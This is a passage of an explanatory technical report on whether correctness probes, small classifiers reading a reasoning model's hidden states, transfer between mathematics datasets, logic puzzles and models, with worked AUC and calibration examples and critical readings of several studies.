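# Do correctness probes trained on reasoning traces transfer to other datasets, subjects and models?

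## What is a correctness probe, and what counts as transfer?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal computations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Researchers train the probe on questions with known answers and leave the language model unchanged. Most recent work applies these probes to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working before the final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples.

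A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes out. It often contains several candidate answers, because these models tend to go back and check. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, a news article from NYU Shanghai, reproduces part of the trace that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when asked for 1 + 1. The model reaches 2 almost at once, then considers binary notation, where the sum is 10, then Boolean algebra, where it might be 1, and continues after that. A grader who has the true answer can mark each of these intermediate answers right or wrong.

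A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a vector called a hidden state, typically a few thousand numbers long. If a simple classifier can predict correctness from these vectors, they contain information about correctness, but the model may not use that information.

A correctness probe could save computation by letting a developer stop a model as soon as the probe gives the model's current answer a high enough probability of being right. But training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, and developers mostly want to use probes on questions where nobody has marked the answers. So it matters whether a probe trained on one dataset, subject or model works on another.

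### How researchers build one

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) describes a four-step recipe that makes a good running example.

1. Run the reasoning model on a dataset and split each trace into paragraphs. A paragraph containing "wait", "double-check", "alternatively" or one of four similar phrases opens a new line of reasoning. Paragraphs on the same line of reasoning form one chunk.
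2. Give the chunks and the true answer to a second model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It extracts the intermediate answer from each chunk, if there is one, and marks it right or wrong. Chunks without an answer join the nearest chunk that has one.
3. Record the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk.
4. Train a classifier to predict the marks from these vectors.

With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, 1,000 problems from one mathematics dataset gave 6,259 chunks. The labels cover only the answers, so solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning count as correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) pointed out that such solutions occur in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which used the same kind of label for an earlier type of answer-checker.

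The classifier is a very small neural network. For a hidden state e it computes

p = σ(ReLU(e·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂)

where p is the estimated probability that the answer is right. The matrix W₁ turns the m numbers of the hidden state into d numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, W₂ combines what remains into a single number, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the W and b values. Zhang and colleagues tried d = 16, d = 32 and d = 0, where the last means leaving out the middle layer altogether. What remains is a linear probe, p = σ(e·w + b), a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries.

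They trained probes for each pairing of six models with four datasets. For each pairing, they selected the smallest network among the ten with the best validation accuracy, a rule that favors linear probes. Of the 24 selected probes, 15 were linear, so a linear probe usually did about as well as a larger one.

Training minimises a weighted loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ w·α·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ]

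Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, N is the number of chunks, w is the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training data, and α is a setting the researchers tune. The loss is weighted because right answers usually outnumber wrong ones. In the 8B model's mathematics traces above, 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so a classifier that called everything right would be 77% accurate. The factor w (about 0.30 for these traces) cancels the imbalance, and α restores some of it. With α = 2, the value chosen here, the loss treats the data as if two thirds of the answers were right. A probe's output probabilities therefore depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data as well as on the hidden states.

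### Ranking and calibration

Two numbers recur in almost every transfer experiment, and they measure different things.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

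Now halve every score. The order stays the same and so does the AUC, but as probabilities the scores are now far too low. Calibration is the property that has suffered. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

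ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |share right in bin b − average probability in bin b|

With two bins, one for scores up to 0.5 and one for scores above 0.5, the lower bin originally holds 0.4 and 0.3. These average 0.35 and half the answers are right, so the gap is 0.15. The upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which average about 0.77, and two thirds of the answers are right, so the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.12. After halving, all five scores fall in the lower bin, where they average 0.30 while 60% of the answers are right, so the ECE rises to 0.30.

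ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the original scores average 0.6, which equals the share of right answers, so the ECE is zero. This is one reason to be careful with small differences in ECE, especially on small test sets.

A probe's calibration can change on a new dataset because the base rate, the share of right answers, is different. For example, a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0.77 would have an ECE of zero on data where 77% of answers are right, but 0.42 on data where 35% are right. Its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, on both. Real probes are less extreme, but a change in base rate can still affect their calibration without affecting how well they rank answers.

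AUC is normally computed over pooled answers to all problems, so a probe could get a high AUC by tracking only how easy each problem is. Within-problem AUC avoids this because it is computed only among answers to the same problem.

### The datasets

Six datasets appear repeatedly in this literature.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.
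- MATH, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, introduced, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
- AIME is an American competition of 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is rare.
- OlympiadBench, by He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *OlympiadBench*, has 8,476 olympiad-level and college-entrance problems in English and Chinese. More than a quarter of them are physics.
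- KnowLogic, which Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCoRE*, now present under the name SCoRE, consists of computer-generated multiple-choice puzzles about everyday situations, such as who sits diagonally opposite whom in a restaurant booth.
- GPQA tests graduate-level science. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, describe its Diamond subset as hard to answer by surface-level retrieval.

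The six datasets are not independent samples of reasoning. MATH includes some problems from past AIME exams, and Hendrycks and colleagues put AIME problems at its top difficulty level, so a probe trained on MATH meets fairly similar problems in AIME. KnowLogic differs from the mathematics datasets in both subject and format. Its questions are multiple-choice, so bad reasoning can still lead to the right answer. This adds noise to the correctness labels, which would lower any probe's score.

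Zhang and colleagues report statistics on models' responses to four of the datasets. The table gives the share of intermediate answers that were correct in their training data for three of the models, and the average chunk length for the 8B model. The two Qwen models and the Llama model are open-weight models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Dataset | Right, Qwen-1.5B | Right, Llama-8B | Right, Qwen-32B | Tokens per chunk, Llama-8B |
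|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64% | 71% | 84% | 328 |
| MATH | 68% | 77% | 84% | 615 |
| AIME | 26% | 35% | 55% | 1,652 |
| KnowLogic | 21% | 44% | 57% | 1,080 |

The base rate of correct intermediate answers depends on both the model and the dataset. The 32B model gets more than twice as many intermediate AIME answers right as the 1.5B model. Chunk length varies just as widely, so when a probe trained on GSM8K is tested on AIME, the problems are harder, the chunks are five times as long and the base rate is half as high, all at the same time.

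The AUC on AIME can also vary a lot by chance, because it rests on few problems and few right answers. Zhang and colleagues trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested on the 30 from 2025, which gave 323 chunks for the 8B model. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% of those chunks, roughly 40, held a right answer.

### What counts as transfer

A probe's source is the dataset or model on which researchers train it, and its target is the one on which they test it. In a transfer test, researchers train the probe on the source and then apply it to the target without changing it. This report distinguishes three kinds of change between source and target.

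The smallest kind of transfer is to another dataset within the same subject. For example, a probe is trained on a language model's hidden states from GSM8K problems, then tested on whether it can tell the same model's right answers from its wrong ones on MATH. Transfer to another subject is a larger step. A probe trained on mathematics traces is tested on logic puzzles or science questions, still with the same language model.

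Moving a probe to another model raises a different problem, because a linear probe has one weight for each entry in a particular model's hidden state. If the other model's hidden states have a different length, the probe won't work on them. Even if the lengths match, the 500th entry may not play the same role in both models. Researchers therefore need either a way to translate one model's hidden states into the other's or features that both models share.

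Training a new probe on the target does not test transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained 24 probes, each from scratch on its own pairing of model and dataset. Their success shows that the method works in many settings, but not that any one of the probes would work in place of another. A claim that a method "works across six models" may mean only that a separate probe was trained for each model. Checking which hidden states each probe was trained on shows whether this is the case. In mixed cases, researchers keep the source probe but use some target answers, labeled as correct or incorrect, to rescale its probabilities or pick a threshold. These cases test less than full transfer does, since part of the method has been fitted to the target.

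In a transfer experiment, a probe trained on the target data provides the standard of comparison. Suppose a transferred probe scores an AUC of 0.65. On KnowLogic, that would nearly match the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on KnowLogic itself, which reached only 0.67 with the 8B model. On MATH, where the probe trained on MATH reached 0.84, the same score would mean that more than half of the signal above chance was lost. Without the target-trained probe, one cannot tell whether a probe transferred poorly or the target had little signal to detect.

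A probe trained on a cleaner or better-balanced source can outscore one trained on a small or noisy target, so the target-trained score is not a strict upper limit. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, capped each training set at 1,000 problems.

The comparison must also use the same model, but the paper's appendix seems to contain an error here. Its transfer tables for the five other models all list the 8B Llama's target-trained AUCs for GSM8K, MATH and KnowLogic. For AIME, the differences printed for the 32B Qwen model imply a target-trained AUC of about 0.81, whereas the main text reports one above 0.9. The transferred probes' AUCs may well be sound, but the gains and losses printed beside them for those five models seem too unreliable to use, including several that appear to show transferred probes beating target-trained ones.

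### Two readings of a successful transfer

Suppose a probe trained on GSM8K works nearly as well on MATH as a target-trained probe does. There are two rival explanations.

On one reading, the probe detects a general signal of correctness in the model's hidden states. This signal would be much the same whether a problem concerns marbles or logarithms, which would explain why a classifier fitted to one kind of problem works on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "do encode a notion of correctness" but fail to exploit it. Chen Zhao, one of the researchers, told NYU Shanghai that models "already have a sense of when they're right".

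The probe may instead have learned features that correlate with correctness in its training data. For example, models tend to answer easy problems correctly, and wrong reasoning may run longer or contain more hedging. A hidden state is computed from the text so far, so it could reflect all of these features. A probe that relied on them would transfer to any dataset where the same correlations hold, without detecting correctness itself. Many of these correlations probably hold across two sets of school mathematics problems.

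Similar worries predate reasoning models. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers, language models that score another model's written solutions, and found that a small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model did much better than a large verifier paired with a small one. They suspected that the verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". Zollicoffer and colleagues later tested detectors that use only the written text. In one test they replaced the final answer with the true one and left the working alone, and in another they deleted the steps that announce the answer. Neither change should have much effect on a detector that assesses the working, but the performance of several detectors changed substantially. Because none of these detectors used hidden states, the result is a reason to run similar checks on probes but not evidence of how probes would perform.

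Both readings predict good transfer between similar datasets, so that result alone cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when associations in the source no longer hold in the target, for instance if wrong answers tend to be longer in the source but not in the target. They also differ when the comparison is between answers to a single problem, because its difficulty is fixed. A text baseline, a classifier given only the written trace, also helps distinguish the readings. If it predicts correctness as accurately as the probe does, the hidden states may add little to the information in the text.

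## Does a probe trained on one mathematics dataset work on another?

A probe trained on one mathematics dataset usually works on another when both contain school-level problems. A probe trained on grade-school word problems can rank a model's answers to high-school problems nearly as well as a probe trained on high-school problems can, and the reverse is also true. Results on competition mathematics are less consistent, partly because even probes trained on competition problems often do worse there.

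Three groups of researchers have tested whether probes transfer between mathematics datasets, each using probes for a different task: judging whether intermediate answers in a reasoning trace are correct, detecting errors in addition problems, and choosing the best of eight complete solutions.

### Between GSM8K, MATH and AIME

Zhang and colleagues applied their probes trained on GSM8K or MATH to the other datasets without retraining. They trained and tested each probe on hidden states from the same language model, and did this for six reasoning models. Five are the Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the sixth is QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team built using reinforcement learning. The table gives the AUC of each transferred probe.

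| Model | GSM8K to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | GSM8K to AIME | MATH to AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The results for the 8B Llama model are the easiest to interpret, because the AUCs of probes trained and tested on the same dataset are known: 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and apparently about 0.80 on AIME. On GSM8K, the MATH probe does as well as the GSM8K probe. On MATH, the GSM8K probe scores 0.80, keeping nearly nine tenths of the MATH probe's margin above chance. On AIME, the MATH probe keeps most of the AIME probe's margin, but the GSM8K probe keeps less than two thirds of it.

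The same comparison cannot be made with AUCs for the other five models, because their appendix tables repeat the 8B Llama's target-trained scores. The repetition is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the accuracy of target-trained probes on GSM8K, reported elsewhere in the same appendix, ranges from 0.76 for the 1.5B Qwen model to 0.91 for the 70B Llama.

Those other results offer a partial substitute for the missing AUCs. For each model, Zhang and colleagues give the target-trained probe's macro F1. An F1 score combines precision (of the answers the probe calls right, the share that are right) with recall (of the right answers, the share that the probe calls right). Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for wrong answers, so a probe can't do well by calling everything right. It depends on the threshold between "right" and "wrong", which AUC does not, so only the order of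 the models is comparable. On GSM8K the two measures line up like this:

| Model | AUC of the MATH-trained probe | Macro F1 of the GSM8K-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Llama-8B | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The two orderings are almost the same. The MATH probe tends to work on a model's GSM8K answers when a GSM8K probe does, and it fails on only one model, where the GSM8K probe also fails. Six models are not many, but this suggests that the differences in the MATH-to-GSM8K column come largely from how much signal about correctness a probe can find in each model's GSM8K answers.

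### Why QwQ-32B fails on GSM8K

The probe trained on MATH probably learned something that applies beyond MATH, even though its AUC of 0.55 on QwQ-32B's GSM8K answers is barely better than guessing. On the same model's AIME answers, it scores 0.87. A probe trained on KnowLogic's logic puzzles also does badly on QwQ-32B's GSM8K answers (0.61), though it reaches 0.81 on MATH.

The GSM8K-trained probe hardly works either. It classifies 99% of the correct answers as correct, but its precision, recall and macro F1 together imply that it identifies only about 4% of the incorrect ones. When Zhang and colleagues test this probe on MATH, its AUC is 0.74, the lowest of the six models. QwQ-32B's GSM8K data therefore seems to be unusual, since it works poorly for both testing other probes and training one.

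The labels may be part of the reason. The grading model compares the result at the end of each chunk with the final answer to the whole problem. Suppose a problem asks how much change a customer gets, and one chunk ends with the correct total price. The grader may mark that chunk wrong, although the model has made no mistake. This could happen often on GSM8K, where problems take several steps. A strong model makes few real mistakes on grade-school problems, so correct subtotals could make up much of its "wrong" class. Zhang and colleagues do not examine this possibility, and checking it would require reading a sample of the chunks marked wrong.

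### How much the AIME scores can bear

The 32B Qwen model's figures of 0.98 and 0.97 on AIME, the most striking in the first table, come from 25 problems and 104 intermediate answers. The full test set has 30 problems, but Zhang and colleagues discarded every trace that ran past 30,000 tokens. The model was probably struggling on the longest traces, so dropping them would make the test easier.

For the other fine-tuned models, the AIME test has 29 or 30 problems. The 8B Llama's AUC of 0.76 with the MATH probe, for example, is based on 323 intermediate answers, about 40 of them right. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.05, and the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.85. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers come from only 30 problems, and answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

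The clustering also makes it easier for a probe to score well by tracking only problem difficulty. Zhang and colleagues do not report within-problem AUC, which would rule this out.

Differences of about 0.05 between AIME scores are therefore too small to rely on, and that includes most of the differences between probes trained on GSM8K and probes trained on MATH. The MATH probe does better on AIME for four of the six models, which fits the idea that probes transfer better between datasets of similar difficulty, but a 4–2 split across six noisy comparisons is weak evidence.

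### From bare sums to word problems

GSM8K and MATH differ in wording, topic, length and difficulty, so it's hard to tell what a probe that works on both is detecting. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied a much narrower case in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They asked whether a probe that detects mistakes in bare sums such as 327 + 471 also detects mistakes in sums a model does while solving a word problem.

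Sun and colleagues mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They gave it three-digit additions and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its result. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and most of its mistakes in these sums are in the first digit, so they labeled an answer correct if the first digit was right. They used 800 sums, half of them labeled correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

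Several of their detectors work in two stages. One probe predicts the digit that the model is about to write, a second predicts the true digit, and the detector reports an error if they disagree. In the simplest version each probe has just two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂. For a hidden state x it computes

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x), digit = 10θ / 2π

The two products place the hidden state at a point on a plane, and θ is the point's angle around the origin. The probe converts this angle to a digit, as if the ten digits were arranged around a clock face. The researchers chose this form because the digits lie roughly in a circle in Gemma's late-layer hidden states. They also tried small neural networks, including one that directly predicts whether the answer is right.

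On bare sums, most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate in the later layers. The second probe predicts the true digit even when the model gets it wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model has already computed, rather than doing the addition themselves. To test this, they trained probes at layer 5 of the model's 26 layers to read the digits of the two numbers to be added, and these probes were 88% to 100% accurate. A probe that could add should therefore also be able to predict the sum at layer 5, but probes can predict the true result only in much later layers.

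For the transfer test, the researchers took GSM8K problems that need only addition, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn them into templates, and filled in new numbers. They had Gemma write each step as an equation in a fixed format, which gave 685 steps, split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate in the late layers. Detectors trained only on bare sums performed similarly, reaching about 85% on the same steps without further training.

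Sun and colleagues' experiment has two advantages over the broader ones: it compares the transferred detectors with target-trained ones on the same model, and it is fairly clear what information the detectors use. A plausible explanation for the result is that Gemma represents the digits of a sum in much the same way whether the sum stands alone or appears in a story about apples. But this is a limited test of transfer, because the operation, the fixed equation format and the token at which the probe reads the hidden state all stay the same, and mainly the text before the equation changes. Sun and colleagues also report consistent results for subtraction and for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model.

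The label is also narrower than in the other experiments. A step counts as correct if the first digit of its result is right, even if the model added two numbers that it should not have added. A probe trained to detect arithmetic errors should not be expected to detect that kind of mistake.

The researchers also used the transferred detector to prompt corrections. When it flagged a step, they told the model that the step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. Judged on the whole number rather than the first digit, 178 of the 200 flagged steps were wrong. If about half of the 685 steps were wrong by this stricter standard, as they were by the first digit, the detector missed about half of the errors. The best prompts led the model to fix 11.8% of the flagged errors, or about 21 steps, without spoiling any of the 22 correct steps flagged by mistake. The model therefore limited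 corrections more than the detector did here, because it usually failed to fix an error after the prompt had pointed it out.

### Picking one of eight olympiad solutions

A probe can also choose between complete solutions. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to the same problem, a verifier scores each one, and the answer comes from the highest-scoring solution. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, built a verifier called a hidden-state reward model (HSRM), which reads the hidden states of the model that wrote the solutions.

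1. The language model writes 64 solutions to each training problem. A program marks the final answers, and a second language model checks those that the program did not mark correct.
2. At the end of each reasoning step, usually a line or paragraph, the verifier takes the last layer's hidden state. A solution thus becomes a sequence of vectors, with one for each step.
3. A small two-layer Transformer, the type of network that language models themselves use, processes the sequence. It shortens each vector to 256 numbers, combines information across steps, averages over the steps and turns the average into a single score s. It has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, depending on the language model.
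4. Training pushes the scores of right solutions above those of wrong ones.

The loss for one problem is

L = (1 / RW) Σ log(1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

where the sum runs over every pair of a right solution i and a wrong solution j, and R and W are the numbers of right and wrong solutions. The loss is small when every right solution scores well above every wrong one. It depends only on differences between scores for the same problem, so adding 10 to all of them would change nothing. A verifier therefore gains nothing in training by recognizing that a problem is easy. Problems where all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, drop out of training. This removes one of the shortcuts open to the probes of Zhang and colleagues, although others remain, such as the length of a solution compared with other solutions to the same problem.

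To test transfer, Li and Zhu trained verifiers on either 500 GSM8K problems or 150 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They used these verifiers to choose among eight solutions to each of 523 English-language competition problems from OlympiadBench. The solutions came from four models in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. At every model size and with either training set, HSRM chose better than EORM, a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads only the written solution. It also came close to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a much larger text-reading verifier trained to judge steps in mathematical solutions. Li and Zhu take this as evidence that the hidden-state signal "captures reusable features of reasoning quality".

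Measuring how much performance the HSRM lost in transfer would require comparing it with an HSRM trained on OlympiadBench, not just with other verifiers. Li and Zhu do not make that comparison in this test, but elsewhere they report how well HSRMs trained on OlympiadBench choose on that dataset, alongside the best simple score for each model. For the three smaller models, the best simple score is the total log-probability that the model assigned to its own text. For the largest, it is the number of steps, with fewer being better.

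| Qwen3 size | Best simple score, accuracy | Target-trained HSRM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| 4B | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| 8B | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| 14B | 52.5% | 53.1% |

Training on OlympiadBench itself gains 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points over the best simple score, or about three to eight problems out of 523. Li and Zhu point out that this comparison favors the simple scores, because it picks the best one for each model after the fact. Even so, if training on OlympiadBench adds so little, a transferred verifier had little advantage over the simple scores to lose.

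All the verifiers in the transfer test also fall far short of a perfect verifier, which would pick a correct solution whenever at least one of the eight is correct. On many problems, then, the model writes a correct solution but the verifier picks a wrong one. The gap between HSRM and the 7B verifier is small compared with this shortfall, so coming close to a strong verifier is a modest achievement. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and needs no training, would also be a useful comparison, but it is not among the baselines.

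Best-of-8 accuracy is also an insensitive measure of a verifier, because the verifier's choice affects the result only when some of the eight solutions are right and others are wrong. Within-problem AUC is computed on just those problems, but Li and Zhu report only accuracy for OlympiadBench.

### Reasoning traces and final answers

Qwen3 can write a long reasoning trace before its solution or write the solution straight away. The OlympiadBench test used Qwen3 with thinking switched off, so the verifier was given ordinary step-by-step solutions. The test therefore provides no direct evidence on transfer between long reasoning traces.

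Li and Zhu ran a separate experiment with thinking switched on, training and testing the verifier on MATH-500. One version read hidden states from the whole output, including the trace, while the other read only those from the text after the trace.

| Model | Hidden states read | Within-problem AUC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Whole output | 0.669 | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Final answer only | 0.736 | 83.7% |
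| Qwen3-4B | Whole output | 0.672 | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Final answer only | 0.884 | 87.0% |

The verifier worked better when it read less of the trace, and much better for the 4B model. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of a trace may reflect a wrong idea that the model later drops, rather than its final answer. The verifier may add to the problem because it averages over all steps, which gives the last few little weight in a long trace.

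The 4B model's jump in AUC raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Within-problem AUC uses only problems with both right and wrong solutions, and there are probably few of those when the chosen answer is right 87% of the time. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with three runs on only 100 test problems. The effect has the same direction in both models, but the 0.884 figure may be based on few problems.

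This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' success with hidden states from the middle of a trace, because they labeled each intermediate answer by whether that answer was right. HSRM labels the whole output by its final answer, so a hidden state from a failed first attempt can belong to an output labeled correct. The labeling rule has to stay the same when a probe is moved to another dataset. Otherwise, what the probe has to predict changes along with the problems.

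### Harder problems

In experiments, probes transfer best when the target is school-level mathematics. A detector trained on bare sums works on simple word problems, and probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH with little visible loss, except on QwQ-32B. Scores tend to drop when the target is competition problems. For four of the six models in Zhang and colleagues' study, probes trained on GSM8K have an AUC 0.10 to 0.17 lower on AIME than on MATH.

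Much of this drop probably reflects how hard it is to judge AIME answers at all from these hidden states, because target-trained probes show a similar pattern. For the same four models, their macro F1 is also lower on AIME than on MATH, by 0.08 to 0.12. For the other two, Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, it is slightly higher on AIME, and the transferred GSM8K probes don't drop by more than 0.01 either. Some of the drop does seem to come from the change of dataset, at least for the 8B Llama, where the GSM8K probe scores about 0.11 lower than the target-trained one. Even that gap is uncertain, because there are only 30 test problems.

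HSRM also generally scores higher on GSM8K than on MATH-500 when it is trained and tested on the same dataset. In one comparison across the four Qwen3 sizes, its within-problem AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68 on GSM8K and between 0.54 and 0.60 on MATH-500. These values vary between experiments (in another, the AUC for the 4B model on MATH-500 was 0.66). A shortage of training problems does not seem to explain the gap. With the 1.7B model, training on 25 GSM8K problems gave an AUC of 0.61, while training on 125 MATH problems gave 0.60.

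One possible reason is that models make different kinds of mistakes on easy and hard problems. On a grade-school problem, a model may well go wrong through a calculation error, and Sun and colleagues found that addition errors produce a similar pattern in the hidden states wherever they occur. On an olympiad problem, every calculation may be correct while the approach misses a case or relies on a false lemma. A probe that learned mostly from calculation errors would have little basis for detecting these mistakes. None of the three groups sorted errors by type, so this explanation is a guess. One could test it by labeling the wrong answers in MATH or OlympiadBench as calculation errors or errors of approach, then checking which ones a GSM8K probe catches.

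## Does a probe trained on mathematics work on logic and science questions?

Probes trained on mathematics work to some extent on logic puzzles, where a probe that had learned only to catch calculation errors would be little use. Probes trained on logic puzzles work rather well on mathematics. There is less evidence on science questions. Most of it is about whether a probe helps to choose among several answers to the same question, and the gains are small or inconsistent.

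### Logic puzzles

Zhang and colleagues tested how well their probes transfer from the three mathematics datasets to KnowLogic, the set of computer-generated puzzles, and vice versa. The table gives the AUC of each transferred probe.

| Model | GSM8K to KnowLogic | MATH to KnowLogic | KnowLogic to GSM8K | KnowLogic to MATH | KnowLogic to AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
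| Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Llama-8B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Llama-70B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

For the 8B Llama model, even a probe trained on KnowLogic scores only 0.67 on that dataset. The MATH probe scores 0.63, about three quarters as far above chance, and the GSM8K probe scores 0.56, about a third as far. These scores come from 320 puzzles and 2,596 intermediate answers, so they are much steadier than the AIME scores.

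In the other direction, the KnowLogic probe scores 0.77 on GSM8K and 0.74 on MATH. Its margin is 84% of the GSM8K probe's margin on GSM8K and 71% of the MATH probe's on MATH. It scores 0.81 on AIME, about the same as the AIME probe, but this result is based on only 30 problems.

Most of the asymmetry between MATH and KnowLogic disappears when each score is compared with that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The transferred probe keeps 76% of the margin in one direction and 71% in the other. The raw AUCs differ because correctness is harder to predict on KnowLogic, whatever the probe was trained on. The asymmetry between GSM8K and KnowLogic remains after the same comparison.

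### Why KnowLogic is a hard target

One likely reason is guessing. Suppose a share g of the right answers are lucky guesses, and a probe scores them just as it scores wrong answers. Comparing a lucky answer with a wrong one is then a coin toss, so

observed AUC = (1 − g) · A + g · 0.5

where A is the AUC the probe would have without the lucky answers. For the 8B model, 44% of the intermediate KnowLogic answers are right. If every puzzle had four options, and the model either worked out the answer or guessed evenly, it would work out about 26% of the answers and guess another 19% correctly. That makes g about 0.42. A probe with an A of 0.84, which is what the MATH probe scores on MATH, would then get about 0.70 on KnowLogic.

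The calculation is crude, since the 1.5B model's errors can't all be random: only 21% of its intermediate answers are right, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Still, guessing alone could account for most of the gap between KnowLogic and the mathematics datasets.

The same noise matters less in training. Lucky answers don't push the probe's weights in a consistent direction, so their effects largely cancel over 7,620 training chunks, and the probe can still find features that go with sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues then test the probe on mathematics, where the labels are cleaner because the model can rarely guess the answer. This would explain why the 8B model's KnowLogic probe scores higher on all three mathematics datasets than on KnowLogic, the dataset it was trained on.

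The GSM8K probe does worse on KnowLogic than the MATH probe, perhaps because MATH is more similar to KnowLogic. MATH includes counting and probability problems, where the model has to go through cases much as it does in a seating puzzle. Its chunks are also closer in length to KnowLogic's. Nobody has tested either explanation. Guessing doesn't explain the gap, since both probes are tested on the same noisy labels.

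Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer suffers because the two domains have different distributions, and their two-dimensional plot shows hidden states from logic and mathematics in separate clusters. But separate clusters don't necessarily make a probe worse at ranking answers. If every KnowLogic hidden state differed from its mathematical counterpart by the same vector v, a linear probe with weights w would add the same amount, w·v, to each score before the sigmoid, and the order of the answers would stay the same. The ranking gets worse only if the features that separate right answers from wrong ones also change.

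### Larger models

Transfer from MATH to KnowLogic improves with model size. The AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.68 to 0.72 across the three fine-tuned Qwen models, and from 0.63 to 0.73 between the two Llama models. The models rank in nearly the same order by this AUC as by the macro F1 of probes trained on KnowLogic itself. That F1 is 0.42 for the 1.5B Qwen model, 0.60 for the 8B Llama, 0.67 to 0.69 for the next three models and 0.74 for QwQ-32B.

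Larger models also guess less. The 32B Qwen model gets 57% of its intermediate KnowLogic answers right. By the same rough calculation, about a quarter of those right answers are lucky guesses, compared with about two fifths for the 8B Llama. Part of the improvement may therefore come from cleaner labels rather than a clearer signal in the hidden states.

Model size helps much less when the probe is trained on GSM8K. The 32B Qwen model's probe scores 0.73, but the probes for the other five models, including the 70B Llama, score between 0.56 and 0.62. When trained on KnowLogic instead, the 32B Qwen model's probe scores 0.83 to 0.91 on mathematics, although the 0.91 comes from the small AIME test.

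Zhang and colleagues concluded from the 8B model that probes do not "stably generalize" to another domain. Across all six models, that conclusion fits transfer from GSM8K to logic but seems too pessimistic for transfer between MATH and KnowLogic.

### Planning tasks

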